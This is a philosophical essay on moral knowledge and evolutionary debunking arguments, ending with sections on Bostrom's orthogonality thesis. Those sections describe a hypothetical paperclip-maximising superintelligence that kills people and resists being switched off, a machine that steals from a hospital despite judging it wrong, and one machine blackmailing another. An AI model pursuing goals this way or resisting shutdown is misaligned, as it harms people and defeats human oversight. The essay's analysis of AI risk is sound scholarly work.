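Quine could also point out that anyone present who understands the words will agree that the cat is on fire, whatever their upbringing, while people's feelings about abortion differ greatly. But nearly everyone who saw the youths would feel that they ought to stop. White's approach therefore works better for the cat than for abortion, and cases like the cat are also where people are most confident that they have moral knowledge.

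Harman would ask again whether the passer-by's feeling is evidence of anything except her upbringing. If a feeling counts as evidence only when moral facts help to explain it, White has not answered him. But if we may also start from feelings we have no particular reason to distrust, and keep those that survive comparison with everything else we believe, the passer-by can know that burning the cat is wrong. An empiricist who takes this view doesn't need Clarke's fitnesses or Moore's non-natural property, and she revises her moral beliefs much as she revises her other beliefs. She can agree with Ayer that there is no separate kind of moral knowledge and still think he was wrong to conclude that there is no moral knowledge at all. But she has to hope that nobody finds a good reason to distrust the feelings she started from, and some philosophers think evolution provides one.

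## Caring for children and adding one to one: evolution and the comparison with mathematics

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that anyone who claims to know an objective value is claiming a very odd ability. He called this the argument from queerness. Suppose a father knows that he ought to sit up with his sick daughter. Mackie thought that if this is an objective truth of the kind Clarke and Moore believed in, knowing it must both tell the father what to do and make him want to do it, whatever else he wants. The act would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, a phrase quoted in the lecture handout *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018). Mackie thought that nothing else in the world was like this, and that we could be aware of it only through a special faculty, "utterly different from our ordinary ways of knowing everything else".

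Mackie objected that values would be strange and would also have no place in the scientific account of the world. Physicists believe in strange things too, such as quarks and black holes, as the encyclopedia entry *The Argument from Queerness* points out, but these have a place in that account. The father can see that his daughter is flushed, and he can take her temperature, but goodness of Moore's kind would affect neither his eyes nor the thermometer.

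The argument doesn't apply to some accounts of moral knowledge. Railton's traveller learned that clear fluids were good for him by drinking them and feeling better, which requires no special faculty. Most readers think Mackie believed that moral values would have to be objective and therefore concluded that there are none, though *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this reading.

Mackie also said that his opponents' best move was "to look for companions in guilt", meaning other things we claim to know that are just as hard to explain. Richard Price, an eighteenth-century Welsh rationalist, had already done so, arguing that the senses can't account for our ideas of number, identity, substance or causation either. Mackie replied that he believed empiricists could account for most of these, and that any they couldn't were as suspect as objective values. Nesseler, who defends Price, thinks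 empiricists still haven't met Price's challenge.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on this strategy, Cowie and Rowland explain that it works only if the sceptic's argument also applies to the companion and giving up the companion would be too great a loss. Even then, we learn only that something is wrong with the argument, not what. A determined sceptic can also accept the loss and doubt both morality and the companion.

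### The father and the lion

Sharon Street's argument begins with the causes of our values. It is what philosophers call a debunking argument, an attempt to show that a belief is unjustified by showing that its causes had nothing to do with its truth.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists judgements that people make in nearly every society, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that being treated kindly is a reason to be kind in return. People could have believed the opposite, but natural selection explains why hardly anyone does. Parents who neglected their own children to look after strangers would have left few descendants.

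Street thinks evolution influenced these beliefs indirectly, through urges our ancestors had long before they could talk. Other animals have similar urges. A bird feels some pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee seems to feel that one favour calls for another. Our ancestors' urges later influenced which judgements people made. If we had evolved more as lions did, a man might feel that the situation called for killing his stepchildren, and their mother might not hold it against him.

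Street asks realists, who believe in truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes, how natural selection was related to those truths.

If the realist answers that there was no relation, then selection pushed our values around as wind and tide push a boat bound for Bermuda, which would arrive only by luck. Most of our values, perhaps including the father's belief about his daughter, would then probably be mistaken. The realist may object that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can assess a value only by relying on other values. If selection distorted nearly all of them, we would be using bad judgements to check other bad judgements.

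The realist may answer instead that selection favoured people who could recognise truths about value, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with her own. On her hypothesis, ancestors who felt they should care for their children did care for them, and so had more surviving descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.

She gives three reasons to prefer her hypothesis. It is simpler, because it doesn't involve truths about value. It is also clearer, because nobody has explained how overlooking one of Moore's truths would kill a creature in the way that overlooking a fire might. Finally, it explains more. People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders, and selection could have produced this tendency in much the same way as parental care. A realist who thinks that outsiders matter just as much can't say that people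 acquired the tendency by recognising that outsiders matter less.

The third reason seems the hardest to answer. A realist might say that selection tracked the truth about children but not about outsiders, but then she needs to explain the difference. Some philosophers still defend tracking. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to tracking theories fail.

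Ethical naturalists are in a better position than Moore. If goodness is Boyd's cluster of human needs, a parent who noticed what her children needed would have had an obvious advantage. Street grants that selection could have made us good at noticing such facts. But she thinks that naturalists must rely on their own values to decide which natural facts are facts about goodness, and selection influenced those values too. Naturalists among the lion-like people might have picked out quite different facts. Williamson replied to her that both groups might still be stating truths.

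Street thought that we should reject realism and say that values depend on our attitudes, rather than conclude that nobody knows what is valuable. The father would then have reason to care for his daughter because of what he values, and it would be no coincidence that selection had led him to a true belief. The drawback is that a lion-like man who killed his stepchildren might be making no mistake, if killing them fitted everything else he valued.

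In *Debunking Arguments*, Justin Clarke-Doane thinks this is the wrong lesson. Suppose a man tells us about a new species of bird, and we then learn that he is a pathological liar. We should stop believing in the bird rather than conclude that facts about it depend on what we believe. Street can answer that we are much surer that parents should care for their children than we are of realism, so if we have to give up one, it should be realism. But that answer won't persuade anyone who thinks the evolutionary story gives us a reason to be less sure that parents should care for their children.

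### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce does think so. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), he imagines that you believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. The discovery doesn't show that Napoleon won, but you can no longer trust your belief. Joyce thinks you should take an antidote, if there is one, and keep an open mind until you find some evidence.

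Joyce argues that natural selection may have acted like such a pill. On his account, it gave people the capacity to think in terms of obligation, desert and fairness, because people who thought in these terms cooperated more reliably than those who merely calculated their interests. This explanation does not presuppose that anyone has any obligations. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified unless we find further support for them.

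Street's argument covers every kind of value, including the judgement that one's own survival is worth something, but it is aimed only at realists. Joyce's argument is only about morality, and he draws the sceptical conclusion that Street wanted realists to avoid. His argument is also a more direct threat to the passer-by who saw the burning cat, because it gives her a particular reason, which she lacked before, to distrust the feelings she was going to start from.

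The Napoleon pill may make the debunking argument look stronger than it is. We know what the pill does, but nobody has shown that our ancestors evolved a capacity for moral thought in the way Joyce describes. Perhaps they evolved only sympathy and a good memory for favours, and worked out the rest by living together. But Joyce may not need the details. As Clarke-Doane says, our moral beliefs must have some explanation, and whatever it is, it will probably not imply that they are true. The debunking argument then rests mostly on Harman's point about what explains our moral beliefs, and evolution is only one possible explanation.

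You can also check a belief about Napoleon in books by people who never took the pill. But if evolution has influenced our moral beliefs in the way Joyce's pill influences beliefs about Napoleon, it has influenced everyone who thinks about morality, so it is not clear what further support for those beliefs Joyce would accept.

### Help from a third factor

Two things can be correlated even though neither causes the other. An ice-cream seller and a swimming pool are busy on the same days because both depend on the weather. In 2010, David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg each used this idea to answer the debunking argument without claiming that natural selection tracked moral truth.

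Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, such as a father's belief that he should look after his daughter. Looking after her is good, other things being equal, because it helps her survive. So the fact that care keeps children alive both explains why people came to believe they should provide it and makes that belief true. Enoch claims only that enough of our beliefs came out right for reflection to correct the others. If he is right, Street was wrong to say that we have only bad judgements to check our judgements against.

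Wielenberg's version is about rights. Suppose that any creature with certain mental faculties has rights, and that nobody can believe she has rights without those faculties. Then anyone who believes she has rights is correct. Evolution gave us these faculties, and they explain both why we have rights and why we can believe that we do.

Critics object that these explanations take moral truths for granted. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Wielenberg assumes that certain faculties give their owners rights, which are the sorts of belief the debunker told us to distrust. Suppose some intelligent creatures had evolved as ants did, and believed that an individual's life matters only as far as it serves the colony. One of their philosophers could argue, as neatly as Enoch does, that their values are mostly correct because the growth of the colony is good and selection favoured beliefs that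 help it grow.

Enoch can answer that her explanation is false, because she starts from a false premise. He can also say that nobody can vindicate any faculty without relying on it. A biologist who explains why our eyes are reliable will mention fires and predators, which people know about largely by seeing them. If this is circular, we all accept this kind of circularity.

But the two cases are not quite alike. In the biologist's explanation, fires and predators affected our ancestors by killing those who failed to notice them, whereas in Enoch's explanation the goodness of survival affects nobody. The biologist might also have found that our eyes are unreliable, and people have in fact learned by looking that straight sticks look bent in water. It is harder to see how Enoch's method could have shown that our basic values were wrong, since it starts from one of them. Enoch also admits that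 some luck remains, since we are fortunate that selection favours something good.

Third-factor explanations show that a realist who holds ordinary moral beliefs can consistently explain why many of them are true, but these explanations don't help someone who has stopped trusting moral beliefs altogether. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the evolutionary story gives us a reason to stop trusting moral beliefs, and the comparison with arithmetic bears on that question.

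### Two lions behind the bushes

Moore compared someone who makes an ethical mistake to a man who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he first added 5 and 7 to get 25. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, quotes this as one of many such comparisons, which go back to Plato. If they are apt, the debunker has a problem, because selection presumably influenced our capacity for arithmetic too, and numbers, if they exist, can't harm us any more than moral facts can.

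Joyce accepted that it would be absurd to conclude that nobody is justified in believing that one and one make two, but he thought his argument did not lead to this conclusion. He said we can explain how believing that they had obligations helped our ancestors without supposing that they had any. But he said we have no idea how believing that one and one make two could have helped them unless one and one do make two.

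An example seems to support his point. Suppose one lion is waiting to the left of some bushes and another to the right. Anna, who believes that one and one make two, stays hidden. Ben, who believes that one and one make nothing, walks out, and the lions eat him. It seems we can't explain why Anna did better without saying that her arithmetic was correct.

Clarke-Doane argues that we can. What matters to Anna and Ben is how many lions there are, and we can state this without mentioning numbers:

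- There is a lion to the left, and every lion to the left is that lion.
- There is a lion to the right, and every lion to the right is that lion.
- No lion is in both places.
- Therefore, there is a lion and a different lion, each to the left or the right, and every lion in either place is one of these two.

This follows by elementary logic. The word "two" in the last line is only a convenience, since we could replace it with "a lion and a different lion". The equation 1 + 1 = 2, however, is about the numbers 1 and 2 and the operation of addition. If there were no numbers, the lions would still have eaten Ben. So we can explain why Anna's belief was useful without assuming that the equation is true, just as Joyce explained why moral beliefs were useful without assuming that they are true.

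Some philosophers have objected that this covers only lions. Anna's belief also helped her with cliffs, berries and enemies, and we may want to explain its usefulness in general. A logical principle about all properties could do this, but Clarke-Doane concedes that many people find knowledge of such principles as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic. He suggests other ways to state the general point, so Joyce's contrast is in doubt, though perhaps not refuted.

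Clarke-Doane's second argument doesn't depend on the lions. Even if the truth of 1 + 1 = 2 follows from the best explanation of why we believe it, this would not show that we are reliable about arithmetic. Every truth of logic follows from every explanation. For example, the explanation of why a parrot says "it is raining or it isn't" implies that it is raining or it isn't, but the parrot is not reliable about logic. An explanation that implies the truth of our beliefs may give us evidence for them, but it doesn't show why we tend to get such things right.

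This distinction also affects a common defence of mathematics. Scientists use numbers to explain the orbits of planets, and they seem to have no similar use for moral facts. Cowie and Rowland call this an important difference because it may give mathematics a justification that morality lacks. But the use of numbers in science doesn't explain how creatures like us came to have reliable beliefs about them. Philosophers of mathematics raised that problem without appealing to evolution, and some have concluded that there are no numbers.

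### Whether the belief could easily have been false

When debunkers say that it would be a coincidence if our moral beliefs were true, they might mean either that we would have held the same beliefs even if they had been false, or that we could easily have held false ones. Clarke-Doane argues that the evolutionary explanation supports neither claim about our most basic moral beliefs.

Most philosophers think that basic moral principles are necessary if they are true at all. If parents ought to care for their children, there is no possible situation in which that principle is false, so we can't sensibly ask what we would have believed if it had been. If we ask anyway, we would probably have believed the same thing. But we would probably also have believed that 1 + 1 = 2 if, impossibly, it had been false.

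The principle also couldn't easily have been false if it is necessary. So we could easily have been wrong about it only if we could easily have believed something else. But according to the debunker, selection made it more or less inevitable that humans would believe in caring for their children. If that belief is true, then the better the debunker's explanation is, the safer the belief is.

Clarke-Doane suggests that nothing can undermine a whole class of beliefs except by giving us reason to doubt that they meet these two conditions. He doesn't claim to know this, and Joyce's pill shows why one might doubt it. Suppose a pill makes people believe that a certain enormous number is prime, and everybody was bound to take it. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime, and nobody could easily have believed otherwise. Yet someone who discovers the pill and has never checked the number should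 surely stop trusting her belief. A defender of Clarke-Doane might reply that, for all she knows, the pill's makers could easily have chosen a different number. That may explain some of our reaction, but probably not all of it.

If the pill is a counterexample, it threatens arithmetic as well as ethics, because natural selection may have given us our elementary arithmetic too. *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) had already argued that the evolutionary challenge applies equally to moral and mathematical realism.

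Mathematicians may be able to explain how they come to have true beliefs in a way that moralists can't. Geometers once argued about whether, through a point off a line, there is exactly one parallel to that line. Now they say this is true in Euclid's geometry and false in others, and that each geometry correctly describes its own kind of space. If every consistent system is true of something, it isn't hard to have true mathematical beliefs. If we said the same about morality, the father's principles and the lion-like man's would each be true of their own kind of "ought", but the father would still have to decide which "ought" to act on. According to Cowie and Rowland, Clarke-Doane now accepts this difference. Ramon Das replies that mathematicians face a similar question about which system to believe. Their question seems less troubling, since a geometer can believe that both systems are true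 of their own spaces, but the father can't both stay with his daughter and leave her.

T. M. Scanlon takes the more relaxed view that we discover truths in both morality and mathematics "simply by thinking about these subjects in the right way". *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that this realism avoids Street's original dilemma because it needs no tracking, but faces another version of it. A philosopher with a lion's values would presumably also believe that he was thinking in the right way.

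### What a toxicologist ought to believe

Norms of evidence are closer to morality than arithmetic is, because they are about what we ought to believe, whereas arithmetic makes no claims about what anyone ought to do. If a toxicologist's tests all show a lethal dose of morphine, she ought to believe that the dose was lethal, even if she would rather not. This seems to be a fact that doesn't depend on what she wants, and it may be as odd as a moral fact.

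Terence Cuneo built an argument on this in *The Normative Web* (2007):

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what we ought to believe.
2. There are facts about what we ought to believe.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo supports the first premise by arguing that both kinds of fact have the features that error theorists find objectionable in morality. He supports the second by pointing out that if it were false, nobody would have any reason to believe anything, including that there are no moral facts. Yet Mackie thought that he was giving his readers reasons to believe this.

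Chris Heathwood rejects the first premise. He thinks facts about what it is reasonable to believe are facts about what the evidence makes probable, which are not odd. Moore's test seems to support him. The question "The evidence makes it almost certain that the dose was lethal, but is it reasonable to believe that it was?" hardly sounds open, whereas "This would cause the most happiness, but is it right?" does. Heathwood could therefore accept Moore's view of goodness and still be a naturalist about evidence.

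But why should the toxicologist believe what is probable? Joyce would say because she wants the truth, or something else that she can get only by having true beliefs. This works well for toxicologists but less well for a mother who would much rather not know that her son is a thief. The stolen watch in his drawer seems to be a reason for her to believe that he is, whatever she wants. Joyce might say that the watch is only evidence, and that whether she has any reason to follow the evidence depends on her aims. Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, thinks that nobody can coherently say this about all reasons for belief. He compares it to the absurdity Moore noticed in saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

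In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Jonas Olson accepted Cuneo's first premise and rejected the second. He argues that if there are no facts about what we ought to believe, then there is no reason to believe the error theory, but the theory may still be true and the arguments for it may still be sound. This position is consistent, but an error theorist who holds it cannot say that his opponents ought to agree with him. Bart Streumer goes further and holds that an error theory about every kind of norm is true but that nobody can believe it. Cowie and Rowland note that Olson does not take his 2014 position in some of his more recent work. One of those papers, *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory*, reconsiders whether morality and evidence are on a par.

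Cowie, in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, thinks that Cuneo's two premises are in tension. The first is that reasons for belief share whatever makes moral facts suspicious, and the second is that reasons for belief exist. Anyone who accepts both must therefore have a special ground for believing in these reasons, perhaps that we can't argue without them. But that ground doesn't support moral facts, because we can argue without those. Zhou and Borchert call this the special property argument. Similarly, a physicist may believe in numbers, odd as they are, because she can't do physics without them. She doesn't have to believe in everything else that is equally odd.

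This is a good objection to the claim that there must be moral facts if there are reasons for belief, but part of Cuneo's argument survives it. If there is even one fact about what people ought to believe regardless of what they want, then an error theorist can't reject moral facts merely because they would be facts about what people ought to do regardless of what they want. Cosker-Rowland defends the strategy against Cowie's objection. A sceptic could still ask what positive evidence there is for moral facts, but could no longer call them impossible.

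Norms of evidence also pose a difficulty for the debunker. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout, sets out the common response that Street's argument would make what we ought to believe depend on our attitudes, just as it does with what we ought to do. Street accepts this extension, but she does not extend the argument to facts about fires and cliffs, because she thinks selection did track the truth there. It is harder for Joyce to accept the extension to norms of evidence, since a person with no justified views about evidence could hardly conclude that the evolutionary evidence discredits morality.

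### An objection to morality alone

A moral sceptic who wants to keep arithmetic and evidence therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on the oddness of moral facts or the influence of selection. Arguments of those two kinds also count against arithmetic and evidence, so they work only against opponents who are ready to be sceptics about much else. Harman's objection that moral facts explain nothing we observe does separate morality from mathematics, if physics really needs numbers. But it also applies to reasons for belief, which don't explain the readings on the toxicologist's instruments either.

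Joyce has suggested objections that may apply to morality but not to evidence. One is that moral judgements assume that people have free will and deserve praise or blame, while judgements about evidence don't. Cowie and Rowland answer that error theorists have yet to show that this assumption is essential to morality. It is probably essential to the claim that a murderer deserves to suffer, but it doesn't seem essential to the claim that the father should give his daughter some water.

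Another is disagreement. Disagreement alone doesn't rule out knowledge, since geologists know that the earth is not about six thousand years old even though some people insist that it is. But geologists can say what settles the question, and people who disagree about capital punishment often can't. Disagreement also supplies a reason, which the evolutionary argument lacked, to think that I could easily have been wrong. If I would have held the opposite view had I grown up two hundred miles away, I have such a reason even if moral principles are necessary truths.

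This objection does apply mainly to morality, but not to all of it. Hardly anyone, wherever they grew up, would have believed that parents have no reason to feed their own hungry child. Societies have differed a great deal over what parents owe to a stranger's hungry child, so on that question people have much better reason to wonder whether they hold their view only because of where they were born.

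## The paperclip maximiser: whether unknowable values would support the orthogonality thesis

Natural selection probably explains why hardly anyone thinks that parents may let their own child go hungry. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) pointed out that no similar process need have shaped an artificial mind. An intelligent alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young. A machine need not care about any of these. Its only final goal, meaning the only thing it pursues as an end in itself, might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible.

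Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He pictured intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. One such agent is a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, that wants only paperclips. It could be dangerous without hating anyone, because people are made of matter it could use and might try to switch it off. In many situations, it would therefore get more paperclips by killing them.

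Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrated this with Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain as other people do, but never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and planning was the ability that mattered for predicting what a powerful machine would do.

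The words "more or less" allow some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom was also writing only about what is logically possible, so it does not follow that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. He did think a goal like making paperclips would be easier to build in than human values.

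Some goals may also fail to last in some environments. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a stronger machine that can read the paperclip maximiser's code. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal in any environment, and the weak version is that each combination is possible in at least one environment. The blackmail example is a problem only for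 the strong version.

### If Hume was wrong about motivation

Bostrom noted that his orthogonality thesis could draw support from the Humean theory of motivation, on which belief never moves anyone without a desire. If the theory is true, believing that killing people is wrong would not by itself make a machine want to stop. This would answer the objection that a clever enough machine would come to hold that belief and stop wanting to kill. But Bostrom did not want to depend on the Humean theory, and he described three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

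A machine might have a desire strong enough to override any desire its beliefs produced. For example, an addict may feel some reluctance to rob his mother because he believes it is wrong, but rob her anyway because he wants the drug more. This example makes it plausible that a desire can override others on a particular occasion, but not that it would persist as the machine became much more intelligent.

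A machine might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs that motivate action. Or its makers might build something that reliably brought about a certain result but had nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire. The dispute between Hume and his opponents would not apply to such a machine.

Bostrom also considered the view that there are objective moral facts which nobody can fully understand without being moved to act on them. This view seems to contradict his thesis, but he replied that an agent might be faultless at planning and still lack a faculty needed to understand these facts. An essay posted online, *the domain of orthogonality*, objects that such an agent would be bad at pursuing many goals. To turn people into paperclips, a machine would have to predict how they would resist, so it would have to understand the morals that guide them. If understanding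 morals makes an agent care about them, the machine would give up its plan.

But to predict what people will do, the machine needs to know only what they think is wrong. A historian can predict that an insulted officer will challenge someone to a duel without believing the code of honour gives the officer any reason to. The essay allows for something like this when it concedes that merely implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate.

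### From unknowable values to any goal at all

People who accept the sceptical arguments about morality may think there is a shorter way to reach Bostrom's conclusion:

1. Nobody can know which goals are worth pursuing.
2. So no intelligence, however great, can learn which goals are worth pursuing.
3. So intelligence puts no limit on an agent's goals.

Bostrom did not defend the orthogonality thesis by arguing that values are unknowable. His thesis leaves room for moral facts, and even for agents who know them. The closest published version of that argument is in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who criticise the standard case for AI risk. They suggest that their opponents could rescue the thesis by claiming that any goal is as good as any other. We could then never know one goal was better than another, and no intelligence could improve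 its goals by reflecting on them. Müller and Cannon add that people who warn of AI risk have neither stated this assumption nor justified it.

Some defenders of the thesis appeal to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". According to the post *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-authors argued in 2025 that facts can be linked into plans but cannot supply the values by which to judge them. This logical gap is not enough to establish the thesis, because even if a machine cannot deduce from the facts whether it ought to stop making paperclips or carry on, we cannot infer from this what it will want.

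The step from the first line to the second is valid only if "nobody" includes machines. Noncognitivists like Ayer and error theorists can say that it does, because on their views there is nothing for anyone to know. Joyce's debunking argument is less useful because it targets beliefs we owe to natural selection, and a machine did not evolve, though one that learned from human writing might pick up the same beliefs.

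The step from the second line to the third is invalid. Neither side of the road is better to drive on, so nobody can know which is better, yet drivers in France all keep to the right. Something other than knowledge might likewise limit the goals of intelligent agents.

The premise that values cannot be known answers one objection to the thesis. Armstrong defends the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and an earlier draft, which he posted online under the same title, describes his target as the thought that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". People who make this objection assume that a clever mind would discover moral truths and then pursue what it had found to be good. If values cannot be known, no mind will make that discovery.

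But a defender of the thesis can answer the objection without being a sceptic, by denying that the machine would act on its discovery. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, says that the thesis does not assume that a superintelligence lacks moral knowledge. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might know that the goal was bad, but in most situations that goal would still give it no reason to adopt a better one.

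### Agreement without knowledge

Intelligent minds might end up with the same goals by making the same mistake. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If this argument contained an error so tempting that every intelligent mind fell for it, and if moral beliefs motivate, then every intelligent mind would respect those rights. Intelligence would limit what agents pursued, even though none of them had any moral knowledge. Nobody has shown that such an error exists, but a sceptic about moral knowledge cannot rule it out merely by pointing out that values are unknowable.

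Minds might also agree because they learned from the same sources. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, using a list of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot, and calculated from the answers how highly it ranked each one. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning had more similar rankings.

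Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converged because developers train them on much of the same text. It is hard to believe that they were converging on moral truth. In the same study, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes that whether language models have values at all is still debated. Even if they do, such agreement does not refute Bostrom, because developers could train a model on different text. It does count against the claim that, because values are unknowable, the intelligent machines people actually build will have widely different goals.

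A limit from learning itself would be more serious, because changing the text would not remove it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. One might conclude that a mind that cared only about paperclips would never pay enough attention to anything else to become intelligent.

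Bostrom could reply that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek information. A paperclip maximiser would want to know about metals, engines and markets, even if it found none of them interesting. But an agent has to know a lot already to see that studying markets will lead to more paperclips, so perhaps it must begin by caring about other things. I doubt anyone can settle this without knowing more about how minds learn, and proving that paperclips are worthless wouldn't make it any easier.

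Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, points out that there are possibilities between intelligent minds being able to have any goal and all of them converging on one. Perhaps intelligent minds that revise their goals settle on one of a moderately large set. The people who build them would then have some choice about which goal they end up with, but less than Bostrom's thesis allows.

### Two plans for making paperclips

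Suppose that a machine wants only paperclips and has two plans. Plan A has a 0.9 chance of producing 100 paperclips, and plan B has a 0.5 chance of producing 120. If a plan fails, it produces none. The machine scores each plan by multiplying the number of paperclips by the chance of getting them:

- Plan A: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- Plan B: 0.5 × 120 = 60

The machine chooses A. Suppose that A involves stealing wire from a hospital, and that the machine is 99 per cent confident that this is wrong. Its scores stay the same, because wrongness is not part of the calculation. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. When it works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, it reacts with "Yes, but so what".

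The result is different if the machine's goal counts doing wrong as a loss of 50 paperclips. If it is sure that B is not wrong, the scores are now:

- Plan A: 90 − (0.99 × 50) = 40.5
- Plan B: 60

So it chooses B. In general, it will choose B whenever its credence that A is wrong, multiplied by the penalty, is more than 30. With a penalty of 50, it must be more than 60 per cent confident that A is wrong. With a penalty of 20, it would choose A even if it were certain that A is wrong, because A would still score 70.

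Some people will object that no number of paperclips should justify wrongdoing. A goal can rule out such trade-offs. Armstrong notes in his earlier draft that many duty-based moralities are equivalent to giving an agent a score of 1 if it always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. An agent with that goal would not steal the wire for any number of paperclips if it was sure that stealing was wrong.

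In all these cases, the machine's choice depends on what counts towards its goal and how confident it is, not on whether it knows anything about right and wrong. The scores would be the same whether its 0.99 came from a sound argument, a programming error or a superstition about hospitals.

Whether wrongness can be known does affect which plan the machine with the penalty of 50 chooses. If it became a moral sceptic, it might have a credence of 0.5 that each plan is wrong. It would then take 25 off both scores and go back to plan A.

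This machine would also have a reason to study ethics. Suppose it is 60 per cent confident that A is wrong and sure that B is not, so that both plans score 60. If it could find out whether A is wrong before choosing, it would have a 0.4 chance of learning that A is not wrong and choosing A, which would then score 90, and a 0.6 chance of learning that A is wrong and choosing B, which would score 60. Its average score would be (0.4 × 90) + (0.6 × 60) = 72, so the answer is worth 12 paperclips to it.

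Bostrom observes that, in the usual models, information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. The original paperclip maximiser doesn't care about doing wrong, so it would not give up a single paperclip to find out what is wrong. Moral scepticism therefore makes a difference only to a machine that already cares about doing wrong.

### Whether the example assumes its answer

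Someone who rejects the Humean theory will say that this example assumes it. The machine's beliefs determine the probabilities, its desires determine what each outcome is worth, and a change in its beliefs never changes its desires. John McDowell might say that if the machine really saw that it was wrong to steal from the hospital, it would already be less inclined to do it. Bostrom's definition of intelligence is open to the same objection. If intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, it is no surprise that it doesn't determine which goals an agent has.

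This is a fair objection to using the example to prove the thesis. The calculation shows what a machine of a certain design would do, not that a superintelligence could have that design. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" in part of his defence, because he assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like maximising paperclips. Bostrom's definition is easier to defend, because a machine that planned brilliantly would be dangerous even if it lacked something philosophers require for full rationality.

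However, giving up the separation of belief and desire does not help the argument from unknowable values. Suppose that believing A to be wrong is enough by itself to deter the machine, as much as losing 50 paperclips would. Its credence of 0.99 then lowers the value it places on A to 40.5, and it chooses B, even though its makers gave it no goal except making paperclips. The belief would have this effect whether or not it was true or justified. So if moral beliefs motivate, there might be no superintelligence that cared only about paperclips, even if values were unknowable.

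The sceptic could add that a superintelligence would not hold moral beliefs that it could not justify. This is plausible for a perfectly rational mind, but intelligence in Bostrom's sense does not guarantee it. He points out that an agent with incoherent beliefs may lose little if it never meets a clever bookmaker who can exploit them, so it may have no reason to correct them. An unjustified moral belief might survive in the same way. The sceptic could say instead that moral beliefs would not motivate the machine. But this follows from the Humean theory, which would support the orthogonality thesis just as well if values could be known.

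### The machines that people could build

Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, sets moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about what it means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He thinks that which motivations people could program into a machine is mainly an empirical question, so he tries to answer it directly.

He admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals.

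This is trivially true for some designs. The machine with the two plans has a rule for scoring outcomes, and its makers could replace that rule without changing how it plans. But human beings and neural networks, the kind of program on which language models are based, do not work like this, so Armstrong needs other arguments for them.

In one of these arguments, he imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world. Suppose its owners connect it to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine uses the oracle to predict the result of each of its plans, then picks the plan that would produce the most paperclips. Together, the two are a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must also think nobody could build the oracle. This is an awkward position, because any superintelligence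 must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it is hard to see why only agents with certain goals could have that ability.

Armstrong also says that anyone who denies that an efficient agent could have a given goal must believe that a society which badly wanted to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Such a person might reply that any intelligent society would lose interest in paperclips long before then. But Armstrong allows that the society may be acting under a threat. If a powerful being would destroy everyone unless they built the agent, they would have a reason to keep working even if they found the goal silly.

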